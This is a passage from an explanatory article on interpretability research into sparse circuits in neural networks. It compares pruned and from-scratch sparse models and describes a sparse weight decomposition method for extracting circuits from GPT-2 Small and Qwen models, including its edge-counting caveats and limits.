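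This cannot explain everything, since the replication on story models also found circuits with fewer nodes. A second difference is when the models become sparse. A model trained with few weights has to organise its computation around them from early on. Pruning starts with a model that developed its computation using all the weights, and short finetuning may not reorganise it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* proposes this hypothesis, which one could test by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch.

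The tasks and the models' sparsity also differ. Choosing between two quotation marks depends on one earlier token, while recognising an alligator requires distinguishing it from 999 other classes in varied photographs. The sparsest language models kept about one weight in 1,000, while the vision models kept at least one in ten. Either difference could explain some of the gap, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

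### Sparse factors of an ordinary model

A third approach keeps the trained model and rewrites its weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

A new set of units sits between A and B. Each unit reads a limited number of inputs through its column of A and writes to a limited number of outputs through its row of B. If a unit reads two inputs with weights 1 and −1 and writes to one output with weight 2, inputs of 0.9 and 0.4 give it a value of 0.5, and it adds 1.0 to that output. The layer's output is the sum of the units' contributions, so researchers can ablate the units one by one. The method chooses A and B, with a fixed number of nonzero entries, to reproduce the layer's outputs on a small sample of text.

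Yan and colleagues first replaced a single matrix in GPT-2 Small and in several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the others to their average values. Their circuits reached the same task performance with fewer edges than circuits from transcoders that preserved the model's predictions equally well, and the method used less than 1% as much text. Ranking units is less likely to find lucky combinations than training all the gates together, but the circuits could still benefit from ablated units whose effects cancel out.

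Part of the advantage in edges follows from how the method counts them. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix that the method replaces has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so each unit in an exact, dense factorisation has 3,840 edges. A sparse factorisation with about 770 units and half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix has about 1,500 edges per unit. A sparse circuit with the same number of units as a dense one therefore has 2.5 times fewer edges. The sparse circuits also contained fewer units than the transcoders' circuits, which is better evidence that the sparse circuits are simpler.

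They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once. The errors accumulated, giving the model a loss of 3.90, which finetuning the nonzero entries lowered to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but used about 140 times as much text. The two models' circuits were broadly similar in size on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the supposed circuit in the model trained from scratch did almost no harm or even helped, so the extraction had not found nodes that the model needed.

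This comparison provides little evidence about the very sparse models of Gao and colleagues, because only about 68% of the weights in the model trained from scratch were zero, and it had no activation sparsity. Small circuits also don't guarantee that individual units are easy to interpret. For a task that involves comparing numbers, Yan and colleagues inspected six highly ranked units. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to grammar or names. They warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning or works independently of the others.
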